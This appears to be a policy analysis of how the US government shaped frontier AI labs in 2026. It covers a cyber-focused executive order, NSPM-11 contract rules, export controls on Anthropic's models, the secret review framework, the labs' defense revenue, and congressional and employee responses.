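The order of 2 June responded to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose skill at hacking had alarmed officials in April. Trump pulled an earlier version of the order over concerns that it could make the United States less competitive in AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the administration's "brief flirtation" with licensing powerful models before it settled on a milder approach.

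In the final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the NSA, a Pentagon agency, decides whether a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Only cyber ability counts, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground.

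Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the labs. Under it, a lab can ask whether a model it is still developing is covered, and give the government access to the model for up to 30 days. The lab and the government then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The aim is to let organisations such as banks and utilities find and fix weaknesses in their software before criminals can use the same model to find them.

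Trump's order gives the government up to 30 days with a covered model before the trusted partners get it, and sets no limit on how long the partners can have it before the public does. Press reports usually describe the 30 days as a period before public release. Suppose a lab gives the government a covered model on 1 September. If officials use the full 30 days, the partners get it on 1 October. If the partners then need three weeks to repair their systems, the public gets it on 22 October.

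Trump also wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement, so a lab could decline the review without breaking the order. He probably had little choice, since he named no statute that would support such a requirement. Just Security, a legal analysis site, argued that courts would immediately thwart a permit system that lacked plausible backing from Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary review leaves gaps if major developers stay out, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

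The White House defended the voluntary approach in a statement quoted in PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. It said it was not overseeing all new models because doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

### NSPM-11 and the threat to end contracts

NSPM-11 is closer to an ordinary use of buying power, since it binds agencies and affects companies through their contracts. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump replaced Biden's NSM-25 and blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". He gave the military and intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their purchasing so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. Hegseth had already demanded much of this from the Pentagon in January.

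Trump also told agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Much of this is easy to defend because no army would buy radios that the manufacturer could switch off during a battle. Anthropic could probably meet the requirement on disabling systems, since it has told a court that it cannot shut down a deployed Claude.

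The words "prevent use of" are harder to interpret. Officials could apply them to a model trained to refuse certain requests, or to the filters that OpenAI says it controls on the classified network. Trump left open whether limiting some uses of a system counts as preventing its use. The answer could decide whether any lab keeps a technical means of enforcing its terms.

Another instruction could change what OpenAI's contract allows without an amendment. Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons by 3 September, and ordered annual reviews of it. The contract bans using OpenAI's technology to direct such weapons only where law or policy requires human control, so a looser directive could narrow the ban.

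NSPM-11 also requires agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to these policies. They may do so for default, meaning the company failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The requirement also covers subcontracts, so a lab could lose its place inside Palantir's software as well as its own agreements. NSPM-11 does not define what counts as a pattern or require a hearing before an agency acts.

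An agency can exempt a company for up to a year at a time for needs such as testing, threat intelligence and urgent operations. The agency's head must report each exemption to two White House advisers. Such an exemption would fit the NSA's use of Mythos, though no official is known to have said that one exists.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to get secure and reliable AI to soldiers and intelligence officers while keeping lines of accountability clear. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed it on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards. But the privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the administration of giving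 "lip service" to civil liberties. EPIC has a point on surveillance, because Trump's ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" does not address Anthropic's complaint about lawful surveillance.

The memorandum does little to set the pace of development, since Trump did not ask any lab to train a new model. He asked for a plan to give agencies more secure computing power, subject to funding from Congress, and wanted them to have new models "without delay".

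### The export control letter to Anthropic

Export controls usually stop a chip, a machine or a technical file from reaching another country. They also cover "deemed exports", in which someone shares controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States. The Commerce Department can use an "is informed" letter to tell a single company that particular transfers require a license, without first writing a rule for the whole industry.

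Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic such a letter on 12 June. It came three days after the company launched Fable 5, a general-use model in the same class as Mythos, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement applied worldwide and included Anthropic's own employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

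Americans could still lawfully use both models. But an online service cannot easily check every user's citizenship, and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone.

The Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) identifies the legal basis as section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which concerns products that might reach foreign military intelligence. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick gave a matching reason, the fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

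Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the controls an unprecedented use of export law because Lutnick aimed them at the mere use of a model. When someone in Paris asks Fable a question, the answer travels to France, but the model's weights stay on the computers that run it. It is debatable whether Anthropic has exported the model in that case. No court appears to have decided the issue before the controls ended.

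The America First Policy Institute, which had also backed the Pentagon against Anthropic, gives an account friendly to the administration. It says someone had shown that users could "jailbreak" the models (trick them into ignoring their safeguards), and that the controls kept the models away from China and other adversaries. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected to how the government had reached its decision. According to Anthropic, officials had helped test the model and assured the company that it was safe. Cato found that the government then justified the controls with verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation.

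Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require a review (S&P Global, 2026).

If a newly released model could help people break into hospital networks, a government would have good reason to act before every agency had finished a review. But Lutnick's remedy was an odd one, because his letter did not restrict Americans, and an American criminal can use the same jailbreak as a Russian spy. The letter protected the public from American criminals only because Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones.

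Anthropic's technical staff were negotiating with the department by the following Monday. In late June, Lutnick let organisations on an approved list, as well as Anthropic's foreign employees, use Mythos 5. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these models.

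On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, citing a new evaluation of diversion risk, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then the government had gained a say in Anthropic's future releases, something it had never secured through a contract.

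### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available as soon as possible. The company did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

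No official is known to have given OpenAI a legal order, and the voluntary framework did not exist yet. But the government had forced a rival's best models offline two weeks before OpenAI complied, which gave OpenAI an obvious reason to take the request seriously. OpenAI may also have agreed that a short delay was prudent, or wanted to stay on good terms with a customer.

Worry about the models' hacking ability probably explains more of what happened in June than revenge against Anthropic does. The Anthropic letter arrived while the Pentagon was fighting the company in court, and the government may have enjoyed putting pressure on Anthropic again. But it then delayed a model from OpenAI, which had given the Pentagon most of what it wanted.

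### The review framework since August

The White House's cyber office reportedly sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. The three companies returned joint edits, so they helped write the terms of their own review. Officials briefed staff from these companies, as well as Meta, Nvidia and others, in early August. They did not plan to publish the text, according to press reports quoted in *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* (Masnick, 2026).

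Trump's order classified the test and the threshold for covered models but, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out, not the framework. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) set out the group's complaint that the executive branch was choosing, without oversight, which companies could release products and which customers got them. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also called for the framework to be published.

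On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, but it had to list them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list. One record is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Officials cite another, a draft executive order from 24 May, for the framework's legal authority, which suggests that they have no separate legal document supporting the review. The other 28 are messages telling labs which trusted partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before its release.

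Those messages run from 25 June to 17 September. The first was sent the day before OpenAI's limited launch, so officials were approving a lab's early customers five weeks before they finished the rules for doing so. The later ones show that officials kept approving customers after the emergency over Fable had passed.

The government claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and that it compiled the partner names from confidential customer lists. That is a fair reason to withhold the names, since a list of organisations repairing their software would interest attackers, but a weaker reason to withhold the general terms of a voluntary program. No court appears to have ruled on the claims, and the framework remained secret in early November. The public may be losing another source of information. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asks about reports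 that officials told the government's AI testing center to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for the legal publication Lawfare. He had made the argument at greater length in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system. But the government now sets the standard a model must meet, helps decide who gets it early, and has told a company when it could launch. A lab that refuses risks a letter from Lutnick like the one he sent Anthropic.

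Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but he objects to a president doing so in secret and without a law. Under the present arrangement, he writes, officials could give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. They could also hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's.

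Analysts with different politics have reached similar conclusions. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order an involuntary preapproval regime in practice, and Cato calls it "a licensing system in disguise". Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, complained of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models.

The administration can answer that no lab is legally required to have a license to release a model in the United States. It has not publicly punished anyone for skipping the review. The controls on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, and Lutnick tied them to a specific security problem. These points would be more persuasive if the framework were public, because a lab or a judge could then check what "voluntary" means in it.

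Conner's description seems right for the few models that cross the threshold, at least for now. A lab can refuse the review, but it would then launch its product knowing that one letter could take it off the market overnight. In one respect this is worse for a lab than an ordinary license, which usually comes with published criteria and a way to appeal.

### How the delays affected the race

The January strategy pushed the Pentagon to get new models into use quickly, but in June the government made two labs wait. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 for at least 12 days. This is clearer state direction by the test of pace than anything in the prototype agreements, because officials slowed the labs down and changed when finished models reached the public.

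Most of the delay affected deployment, since a lab can keep training its next model while officials examine the current one. Anthropic was a partial exception because for about two weeks it needed a license to let its foreign employees use its two best models. Researchers who rely on those models to write code would have worked more slowly, but nobody has published an estimate of the lost time.

Delays can also change how labs race. While Fable was offline, Anthropic's rivals could pursue its customers, so a hold on a single company mostly shifts business to its competitors. A hold on every covered model would slow the American labs more evenly and give each a reason to finish training earlier, so that the review did not delay its launch. A lab might also weaken a model's hacking skills to stay below the threshold, although the government keeps that threshold secret.

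RANE, a risk analysis firm, warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. A delay of a few weeks is unlikely to decide a technological race, but the damage to foreign sales could last longer, because a company in Germany that built its software on Fable learned in June that the US government could cut off its access with a letter.

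## How much money defense contracts bring the labs

In June 2026 the government changed two labs' release dates without paying either company. Defense contracts would also give the Pentagon financial influence if the labs needed its money to train their models, but they do not appear to need it, since known defense revenue is a tiny part of what they earn. The partial exception is xAI, whose owner, SpaceX, gets about a fifth of its sales from the government.

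### What the Pentagon has committed

The four prototype agreements of 2025 have a combined ceiling of $800 million, of which the Pentagon obligated about $8 million at signing. Department of War notices list xAI's award under the name AIQ Phase LLC.

The HigherGov records for Anthropic, Google and xAI date from August 2025, so they would not show later orders. OpenAI's more recent record shows that its contract's potential value had risen by one dollar by 31 March 2026, a month after an amendment extended the company's work to classified networks. Either the classified work had brought OpenAI almost no new money by then, or the government was paying for it some other way.

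OpenAI has other military income. In October 2025 US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on computer networks, gave the company a one-year agreement for training on an AI platform. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001* lists all $3.5 million as obligated, more than CDAO had committed under the $200 million agreement. Jack Poulson, a journalist who wrote about the Cyber Command deal, complains of "crumbling public transparency" for contracts of this type, so the known sums are a minimum.

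### The share of revenue

Suppose a lab has annual revenue of $20 billion. An agreement worth up to $200 million over two years can bring in at most $100 million a year on average, or 0.5 percent of that revenue.

The share is even smaller when calculated from Anthropic's actual revenue. In October 2026 the company published a prospectus, the document a company must issue before it sells shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone. At the third-quarter rate, a full year's revenue would be $67.2 billion, and $100 million is 0.15 percent of that. The Pentagon actually obligated $2 million, or $1 million a year, which is about one dollar in every $67,000 of revenue.

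The agreement was much larger relative to Anthropic's revenue when the company signed it. Anthropic's revenue was $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025, so $100 million a year would have been about 4 percent of its revenue at the time. Its half-year revenue then grew more than thirteenfold, while the agreement's ceiling stayed the same.

The best figures for xAI come from SpaceX's prospectus. *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026) gives 2025 revenue of $3.2 billion for SpaceX's AI business, which combines xAI with the social network X. OpenAI claimed $10 billion in annualized revenue when it signed its agreement, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in roughly $400 billion in 2025.

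| Company | Annual revenue used | Full ceiling, at $100 million a year | Known obligations, at $1 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $67.2 billion (third quarter of 2026, times four) | 0.15% | 0.0015% |
| OpenAI | $10 billion (annualized, June 2025) | 1% | 0.01% |
| xAI and X | $3.2 billion (2025) | 3.1% | 0.03% |
| Google's parent, Alphabet | About $400 billion (2025) | 0.025% | 0.00025% |

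The table covers only the prototype agreements, and Meta has none. OpenAI's revenue figure is old, so its current share is almost certainly lower. The share for xAI may be too low, because the $3.2 billion includes X's advertising revenue.

Anthropic said that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). One percent of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $330 million, so these contracts could still bring in much more than the prototype agreement. The figure may also exclude what Anthropic earned through contractors such as Palantir. The share might have been higher if the government had not spent much of 2026 trying to stop using Claude.

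### The cost of computing

Pentagon revenue is even smaller relative to what the labs spend on chips and data centers. SpaceX's AI business made $12.7 billion of capital investments in 2025. According to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*, it spent another $7.72 billion in the first three months of 2026, which is about $86 million a day. At that rate, the full $200 million would cover a little over two days of spending, and the $2 million that the Pentagon obligated would cover about half an hour.

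Anthropic has promised to spend far more. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, presumably because he includes other kinds of contract. Private investors are paying for the early part of this. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it on hand.

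On these figures, none of the four companies comes close to meeting the funding test for state direction. If the Pentagon canceled all its prototype agreements, the companies could quickly raise enough from investors to replace the money.

### ChatGPT for a dollar

In 2025 the labs offered their products to the government for almost nothing. In August OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for a year at $1 per agency. There are 441 federal agencies, so OpenAI would have earned $441 if all of them had signed up. Anthropic matched the $1 price for all three branches of government, and Google charged 47 cents. In September xAI charged 42 cents, which GSA (2025) advertised as its lowest price and longest offer so far.

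GSA credits its AI agreements with saving the government about $1.4 billion and widening access to AI tools for some 3.5 million employees. The claimed savings equal $400 per employee and are about 175 times what the Pentagon obligated to the four labs at signing. The figure probably overstates what the companies gave up, because few agencies would have bought this much AI at full price. Still, the labs seem to have given the government more in discounts than they received from the Pentagon under the prototype agreements.

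Built In's *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government* describes the offers as a bid for long-term federal contracts. Software companies often sell this way, and a free trial costs them little if users come to depend on the product. OpenAI says more than a million government employees already have access to ChatGPT.

The cheap offers for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were due to expire on 30 September 2026, and OpenAI replaced its offer with half-price, usage-based pricing. FedScoop, which covers government technology, reported that month that nobody had announced renewals for Gemini or Claude. If agencies keep using ChatGPT heavily at half price, OpenAI will start to earn substantial sums from them, and the revenue shares above could rise, though they would have to rise a great deal to matter.

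### Where the Pentagon's AI money goes

The Pentagon spends a lot on AI, but very little of the known total goes to frontier labs. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) covers federal contracts whose descriptions mention AI. Those that began between September 2023 and March 2026 had a potential value of $91.8 billion, almost 99 percent of it from the Pentagon. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion to these contracts.

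The labs' $8 million is about 0.1 percent of those obligations. The Pentagon has also been slower to commit money to the labs than to other suppliers. Agencies had obligated about 8 percent of the potential value of all the contracts, compared with 1 percent for the four labs' contracts.

The count is rough because a search for "AI" in short descriptions can miss contracts that use other words and include large contracts in which AI plays a minor part. Many contracts also have no industry code yet, so the data don't properly distinguish a drone from the software that flies it. Denford and colleagues found that large, established vendors now dominate by value.

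Pentagon budget requests for AI combine hardware and software. Washington Technology reported in July 2025 that the Pentagon was seeking billions of dollars for AI and autonomous systems, from "wingman" drones that fly beside fighter jets to robotics and AI research. For fiscal 2026 it requested about $13.4 billion for autonomy, including some $9.4 billion for aerial drones. Most of the rest was for vessels, ground vehicles and the software that connects them. Aircraft makers and companies like Anduril would get most of that money. A frontier lab might supply a model for some of the software, but the Pentagon's total "AI budget" is almost no help in estimating the lab's income.

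### When military buying carried an industry

Government buying has created a technology industry before. In the early 1960s, integrated circuits, which put many electronic components on one chip, were too expensive for most commercial products. The military and NASA bought them because missiles and spacecraft needed small, light, reliable electronics. The largest early uses were the guidance computers for the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo moon program.

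Estimates usually put the US government's share of American companies' integrated circuit sales at 100 percent in 1962, a little over 70 percent in 1965, and under 40 percent in 1968. Over those years, the estimated average price fell from about $50 to between $2 and $3. The government was spending far more on circuits in 1968 than in 1962, but commercial sales had grown faster. Early military orders had let manufacturers learn to make circuits cheaply enough for computer companies to afford.

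Even then, the state did not direct everything. Texas Instruments and Fairchild invented the integrated circuit largely with their own money. But without government orders in 1962, they would have had almost no customers and would have expanded their factories later, so this case easily meets the funding test.

The frontier labs had hundreds of millions of users and a great deal of private capital before the Pentagon signed with any of them directly, and the military now buys a product that commercial customers have already paid to develop. For the 1962 comparison to hold, Anthropic would need to get nearly all of its revenue from the government, but it gets under 1 percent.

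Palantir is a closer modern parallel. It earned $2.4 billion from government contracts in 2025, or 53.7 percent of its revenue, according to TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*. A company that depends so heavily on the government would find it very hard to refuse its demands. Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon's business, which is one reason the government also threatened Anthropic's other customers.

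### What a contract is worth beyond the money

A small contract can matter more to a lab than its dollar value suggests. It can help the lab obtain security clearances, reassure cautious buyers such as banks, and give officials a reason to protect the company. A lab that loses the contract may also lose commercial customers who work for the military. If these effects are large, comparing the Pentagon's contract obligations with the lab's revenue badly understates its influence over the lab.

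The clearances are valuable, but a lab can pay for help getting them. Palantir's FedStart program handles much of the security paperwork for other companies for a usage-based fee, and Anthropic joined it in 2025. Nobody seems to have estimated the value of the reassurance that a Pentagon contract gives other buyers. Political protection is even harder to measure, and OpenAI's cooperation with the Pentagon did not prevent a delay to GPT-5.6.

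Losing commercial customers is the most serious of these risks. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) argued in March that the dispute endangered the money investors had put into the company. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that the fight could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end. Customers might delay or drop purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. These are warnings about what might happen, and a company selling shares has good legal reasons to list every danger it can think of. Anthropic's list runs to about 94 pages.

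The prospectus shows how the damage could spread to Anthropic's commercial business. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8 billion. That is an average of about $1.7 billion each, more than eight times the ceiling of the Pentagon agreement. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all supply the Pentagon. If the government could have enforced Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, those three companies would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

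The order never took full effect, so Anthropic's accounts don't show whether its forecast of billions in losses was right. Revenue growth did slow to 45 percent in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz mostly blames unpopular models, stronger competition from OpenAI and users' unease about how long Anthropic keeps their data. His explanation does not depend on the Pentagon's actions. The court record gives good evidence that the threat worried commercial customers, but estimating the lost revenue would require knowing what similar customers without military work did over the same months.

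The government's indirect leverage is easiest to measure at xAI. Its owner, SpaceX, had revenue of about $18.7 billion in 2025, and Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) reports that a fifth of it came from US agencies. That is about $3.7 billion, more than SpaceX's whole AI business earned. SpaceX told investors that good relations with those agencies were critical, so an official who wanted Grok's terms changed could use the company's other government work as leverage without mentioning the prototype agreement.

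## What Congress, employees and disclosure have changed

The courts stopped the wider boycott of Anthropic but let the Pentagon keep the company out of military work. Members of Congress, the labs' employees and journalists have also tried to influence the deals, usually with less power than a judge. Their clearest success so far is the surveillance clause that OpenAI added to its contract in March 2026, after experts had read the published wording and employees and customers had complained. Congress has drafted limits on military AI that would go much further, but had not passed them by early December.

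### Letters without a public reply

Congressional objections began while the supply chain designation was still a threat. In February, Senator Edward Markey's office published a letter calling the Pentagon's threats "outrageous and illogical", but Hegseth later carried them out.

On 23 March Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote to Hegseth and to Sam Altman. She asked Hegseth what evidence supported the designation, which milder measures he had considered, and whether anyone had drafted an order under the Defense Production Act. She pointed out that the Pentagon could have ended its contract with Anthropic, or kept using Claude only on unclassified systems. She also asked for the terms the Pentagon had offered Anthropic and OpenAI, which would show whether it had given OpenAI wording that it denied Anthropic. In letters that the Office of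 Senator Mark Warner (2026) published the same month, senators questioned companies that had reportedly accepted "any lawful use".

Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth again on 6 July, after the Pentagon had announced its eight suppliers for classified networks. She said that, despite earlier requests from Congress, the Pentagon had disclosed nothing about the contracts beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text of all eight contracts by 20 July, and for the Pentagon's reasons for choosing Reflection, a start-up that had not yet publicly released a model. She also urged seven of the companies to publish their contracts themselves (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts*, 2026).

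Neither Hegseth nor the companies appear to have answered publicly. A single senator in the minority party cannot force them to answer, and no contract is known to have changed because of the letters.

House members got at least a partial explanation by questioning an official in person. Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on Anthropic blacklist and AI procurement rules* summarises a hearing at which Representative Sara Jacobs asked Michael Duffy, the undersecretary for acquisition, whether the Pentagon had explored narrower options. Duffy said officials had consulted him before the designation. He defended it by arguing that AI services create unusual vulnerabilities because their makers keep updating them. The D.C. Circuit later relied on much the same argument.

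### What Congress has put into law

Congress legislates on AI mostly through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). The fiscal 2026 act became law in December 2025, before the dispute with Anthropic was public.

The AI provisions in the FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) treat suppliers largely as a security problem. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* describes a section that requires the Pentagon to develop security standards for the AI it buys, covering tampering, data theft and risks from a supplier's workforce. In *AI Supply Chain and Security*, the law firm Freshfields told companies to expect strict requirements.

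The act also requires a standard way to assess the models the Pentagon already uses, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold. That could address some of the complaints about testing that followed the 2025 awards. A new steering committee of senior officials must write policy on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (systems that could match people at most mental work). The committee may influence how the Pentagon prepares for future models, but its task is to govern them rather than order them from a lab. None of these provisions limits what the military may do with a model or protects a company that rejects a contract term.

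One attempt to add such protection failed. Representative Sam Liccardo proposed amending the Defense Production Act to stop agencies from blacklisting a company for refusing to deploy high-risk technology. Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* quotes an opponent who thought the amendment premature because Congress had not "even figured out what to do on artificial intelligence". That is a fair description of Congress, but the Pentagon penalized Anthropic before Congress had worked out a position.

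### The limits still before Congress

Several Democrats introduced bills on military AI in the months after the designation. The first, announced by the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin (2026), covered surveillance and autonomous weapons, which were Anthropic's two concerns, as well as nuclear launches. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill went further by banning AI from choosing nuclear targets. According to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026), her bill had no co-sponsors, and she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the fiscal 2027 defense bill.

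The Senate Armed Services Committee put a milder set of rules into its draft of that bill in June. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) traces most of the text to a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. Slotkin told NOTUS (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*) that limits would not have entered the base text if they were controversial.

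The Senate draft would require that people be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and shut it down. The military would have to record how the system selected its targets, and log failures and near misses. AI could never decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it was trying to regulate autonomous weapons rather than stop them.

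| Measure | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense act for fiscal 2026 | Security standards and assessments for AI | Law since December 2025 |
| Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act | Bans on AI nuclear launch, spying on Americans, and killing without human authorization | Introduced 17 March; not enacted |
| Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Similar bans, extended to nuclear targeting | Introduced 2 June; not enacted |
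| Liccardo's amendment | No blacklisting of companies for refusing high-risk uses | Failed in committee |
| Senate defense bill for fiscal 2027 | Detailed rules for autonomous weapons | Through committee; not enacted |
| House defense bill for fiscal 2027 | An order to the Pentagon to update its own directive | Passed by the House in July; not enacted |

The 2027 bill has stalled for reasons that have little to do with AI. Senate Democrats blocked it on 14 July over the war with Iran (CBS News, 2026, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*). The House passed its own version that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On 3 December the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, took a procedural step toward combining the defense bill with a measure to keep the government open after 11 December. He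 said the defense bill had "come together" well enough to pass (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). The leaders had not yet released the text of a deal, so the House's looser instruction could still replace the Senate's limits.

If the limits survive, they could change the effect of existing contracts without renegotiation. For example, OpenAI's ban on directing autonomous weapons depends largely on a Pentagon directive that President Trump has ordered the department to rewrite. The Senate draft would put the directive's review process and its requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, so the Pentagon could not remove them on its own. Government lawyers could still argue that "judgment" is a weaker requirement than "control".

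A law would also cover more than any company's usage policy. Anthropic's limits, for example, only ever covered Claude. If Congress required a warrant before the military could use AI to search purchased phone location data about Americans, every contract for "any lawful use" would exclude such searches without a warrant from the day the law took effect, whichever lab supplied the model. The ban would also cover open models such as Nemotron.

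The Senate draft is weakest on domestic surveillance, where Liang found it less specific than the other Democratic proposals. Anthropic's main argument was that surveillance law has gaps, and the draft, which is the bill closest to passing, may leave many of them open. Its enforcement is also weak because it relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department proposed to cut by two-thirds.

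### Employee protest in 2026

Employees at OpenAI and Google tried to stop the deals before their companies signed them. Gizmodo reports that 96 OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking their leaders to "continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a joint letter with a similar request, according to TechCentral.ie. OpenAI signed its deal on 27 February, and Google signed one two months later.

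On 13 March employees of both companies, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief at the D.C. Circuit supporting Anthropic's request to suspend its designation. Anthropic was a competitor, and OpenAI was about to replace it on classified networks. The court's docket lists eleven other briefs supporting Anthropic that month, from groups including retired military officers, former judges and Catholic theologians. The judges denied the request in April and upheld the exclusion in September, so the employees' brief had no visible effect on the result.

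Protest probably had more influence on OpenAI's contract. Critics urged people to leave ChatGPT for Claude, which became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store, and covered the pavement outside OpenAI's offices with chalk. Some of Altman's posts that weekend seemed meant to calm his staff, according to Fortune (2026). On the Monday, OpenAI published tighter wording on surveillance, moving so quickly that the two sides reportedly had not formally signed the change by the next morning (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns*, 2026). Employees had asked OpenAI to refuse the Pentagon's demands, but the company instead improved a clause in a contract it had already accepted. Customers and legal experts had also pressed for changes, and nobody outside the company can say which group mattered most.

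Google's employees achieved more in 2018, when the company gave up further work on Project Maven after thousands signed a petition and some resigned. No comparable wave of resignations seems to have followed the deals of 2026, partly because the work is different. Google supplied Maven with software for a particular military task, so engineers could hold the project back by refusing to work on it. A general model already exists when the Pentagon asks for it, so the staff who trained it have no simple way to withhold it. Refusing had also become riskier for companies. Google lost a contract in 2018, but by March 2026 the industry had seen the government try to cut Anthropic off from its other customers.

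Employees still have some power over custom work, such as drone software or OpenAI's military models, because companies need them to build it. The engineers OpenAI places with the military may also see misuse that nobody else outside the government can. MeriTalk describes a bill that would protect personnel who report AI misuse or civil liberties violations and give them confidential ways to do so. If it covered contractors' staff, it might do more than an open letter, since people with security clearances cannot freely publish what they have seen.

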